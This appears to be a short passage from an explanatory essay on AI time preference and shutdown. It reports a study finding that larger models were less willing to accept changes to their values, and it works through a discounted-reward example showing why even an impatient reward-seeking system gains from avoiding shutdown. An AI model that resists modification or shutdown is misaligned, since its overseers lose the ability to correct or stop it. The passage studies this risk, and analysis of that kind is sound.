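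Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their own values. *Utility Engineering* raises the concern that they might not accept shutdown or modification, but cautions that this finding does not show current models actively resisting. The paper measured these attitudes separately from time preference, so the results do not show that patience causes them.

A short horizon also would not remove every reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system cares only about its own reward and gets 1 unit per step while it runs and nothing afterwards. If it is switched off, it loses 100 units of discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 units with a factor of 0.8. The less patient system would still give up some reward to keep running, though less than the more patient one.
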